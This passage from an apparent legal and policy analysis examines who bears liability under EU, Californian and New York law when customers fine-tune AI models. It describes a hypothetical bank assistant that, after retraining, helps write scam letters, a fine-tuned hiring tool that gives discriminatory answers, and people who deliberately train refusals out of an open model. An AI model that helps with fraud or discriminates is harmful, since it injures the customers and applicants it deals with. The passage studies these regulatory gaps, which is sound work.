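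OpenAI could also be liable if the component was defective. It would presumably argue that the model refused harmful requests until the bank trained it. An injured person could reply that OpenAI allowed customers to fine-tune the model, that it could foresee them using harmless data, and that a model sold for this purpose should withstand such training or come with a warning. The Directive supports that reply by treating changes that a manufacturer authorises as within its control. Courts have yet to decide how this rule applies when the manufacturer authorised fine-tuning in general but never saw the data.

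A modifier can avoid liability by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product it did not affect. For a fine-tuned model, the best evidence would come from putting the same harmful requests to the base model and the fine-tuned one. If both gave the dangerous answer, the bank would have a reasonable defence. A bank that had never run this comparison might struggle to do so once the base model was retired. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if they fail to. The Directive generally excuses defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have been publishing work on how fine-tuning weakens safeguards since 2023.

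The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. A pensioner who loses €5,000 to a scam letter written by the bank's AI assistant would have to rely on other national law, which usually means proving that the bank was at fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

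For harms that the Directive does cover, a company can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. The terms between the bank, Microsoft and OpenAI can only determine who reimburses whom afterwards.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning by the developer. The bank's fine-tuning job of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations is about 24 million times smaller than that threshold. Adapting a frontier model wouldn't make the bank a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on how much computation the bank itself used or intends to use.

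Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no figure for "substantially". Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications count. A loss of refusals could in principle count, but the duty applies to versions that the developer itself releases. The law also deals with catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and not with smaller harms such as an assistant helping with scam letters.

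New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to take much the same approach as California's law. The version the legislature first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate its answers) if the computation cost more than $5 million, but it had no similar rule for ordinary fine-tuning.

California came closer to regulating derivative models in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and spent more than $10 million doing so, would have taken on a developer's duties. Below that level, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not cause critical harm. The threshold was similar to the Commission's, but the bill made someone responsible both above and below it.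 It too covered only extreme harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The experiments with small fine-tuned models partly support that objection.

No American court seems to have decided, in a reported ruling, who is liable for a model that a customer has fine-tuned. The closest case is probably *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot's maker and against Google, which the teenager's mother accused of supplying a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided how to divide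 responsibility. Ordinary negligence law still applies to the bank, the platform and the developer, but it mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed.

### Three cases

The table applies these rules to three derivatives, each made with a small fine-tuning job.

| | Support assistant that loses refusals by accident | Hiring tool | Safeguards removed on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier passes the EU's one-third test | No | No | No |
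| High-risk system in the EU | Not normally | Yes, if it ranks or filters candidates | Depends on its use |
| New EU product liability rules | Injury, but not money lost to a scam | Injury, but not discrimination | Injury, if supplied commercially |
| Frontier developer in California or New York | No | No | No |

For the support assistant, the bank's main AI Act duty is to make sure that account holders know they are dealing with an AI. The assistant could become high-risk if the bank also used it to judge who should get a loan. According to Mayer Brown, draft Commission guidance from May 2026 also treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. Advertising an assistant that "handles everything about your mortgage" could therefore make it high-risk.

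If a recruitment firm fine-tunes Llama 3.3 70B on past hiring decisions and sells a tool that ranks applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but not of the model inside it. CERRE describes a similar tool built only with written instructions, and the result is the same because a tool's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Under the draft guidance, a tool that writes a job description from requirements set by a person may be exempt, but one that generates the requirements is high-risk.

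The firm and the model's supplier must agree in writing on what information and technical access the firm will get. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt from this requirement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so Meta can't rely on it for Llama. It's unclear whether a standard licence with no warranty would count as the written agreement.

The high-risk rules would at least direct the firm's tests towards bias, which is roughly the right problem. In the credit-risk experiment by Seth and colleagues, general refusals hardly fell, but discriminatory answers became far more common. If the firm launches the tool in early 2027, however, the rules will apply only if it significantly changes the tool's design after 2 December 2027. Retraining the tool each year on the latest applications might not count as such a change. CERRE treats routine retraining as an ambiguous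 case, even when it slightly shifts how the system performs for different groups.

**Deliberate removal of safeguards.** Like the bank, someone who downloads gpt-oss-20b, trains away its refusals and publishes the result is not a provider under the one-third test. The Product Liability Directive doesn't apply either if they give the model away outside any business. Criminal law may apply to what they or others do with it. The defence ministry that wants fewer refusals is in a different position because the AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

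EU law does address missing safeguards directly for one kind of content. Amendments from July 2026 ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. The possible safeguards listed in the amendments include refusal training, filters and abuse detection.

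A company that fine-tunes an image model and offers the result to the public therefore has a strong reason to check that the model still refuses such requests. The base model developer's own legal exposure could depend on whether a small fine-tuning job counts as "significant technical modification". Such a job takes little computation but some skill, and it is unclear from the text whether it qualifies.

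### Where nobody has to retest

Suppose the bank retrains its assistant on new customer chats in January 2027, and the retrained model starts helping to write scam letters. The bank doesn't count as the provider of a general-purpose model, because the training job was too small. The assistant isn't high-risk, so the change doesn't require a new assessment. OpenAI has duties for the model it released, but it can't see the retrained version, and even the duties for systemic risk concern large-scale harms rather than individual frauds. Microsoft ran the training and hosts the retrained model, but the AI Act has no specific rule for a platform that fine-tunes another company's model for a customer.

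Nobody in this chain has a clear statutory duty to measure refusals again after fine-tuning. The bank's contract requires it to test the assistant, but not to measure refusals. Product liability gives the bank some reason to do so, but it mainly covers physical and psychological injuries, and a bank's assistant is most likely to cause other kinds of harm. Banking regulators may expect some testing under their general rules on risk and outsourcing, but a retailer using the same assistant would have no such regulator.

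Microsoft checks fine-tuned OpenAI models before deployment, which partly fills the gap, but the check's published categories don't include fraud. Microsoft also sets the threshold, and the AI Act's rules on modifiers wouldn't stop it from raising that threshold or dropping the check.
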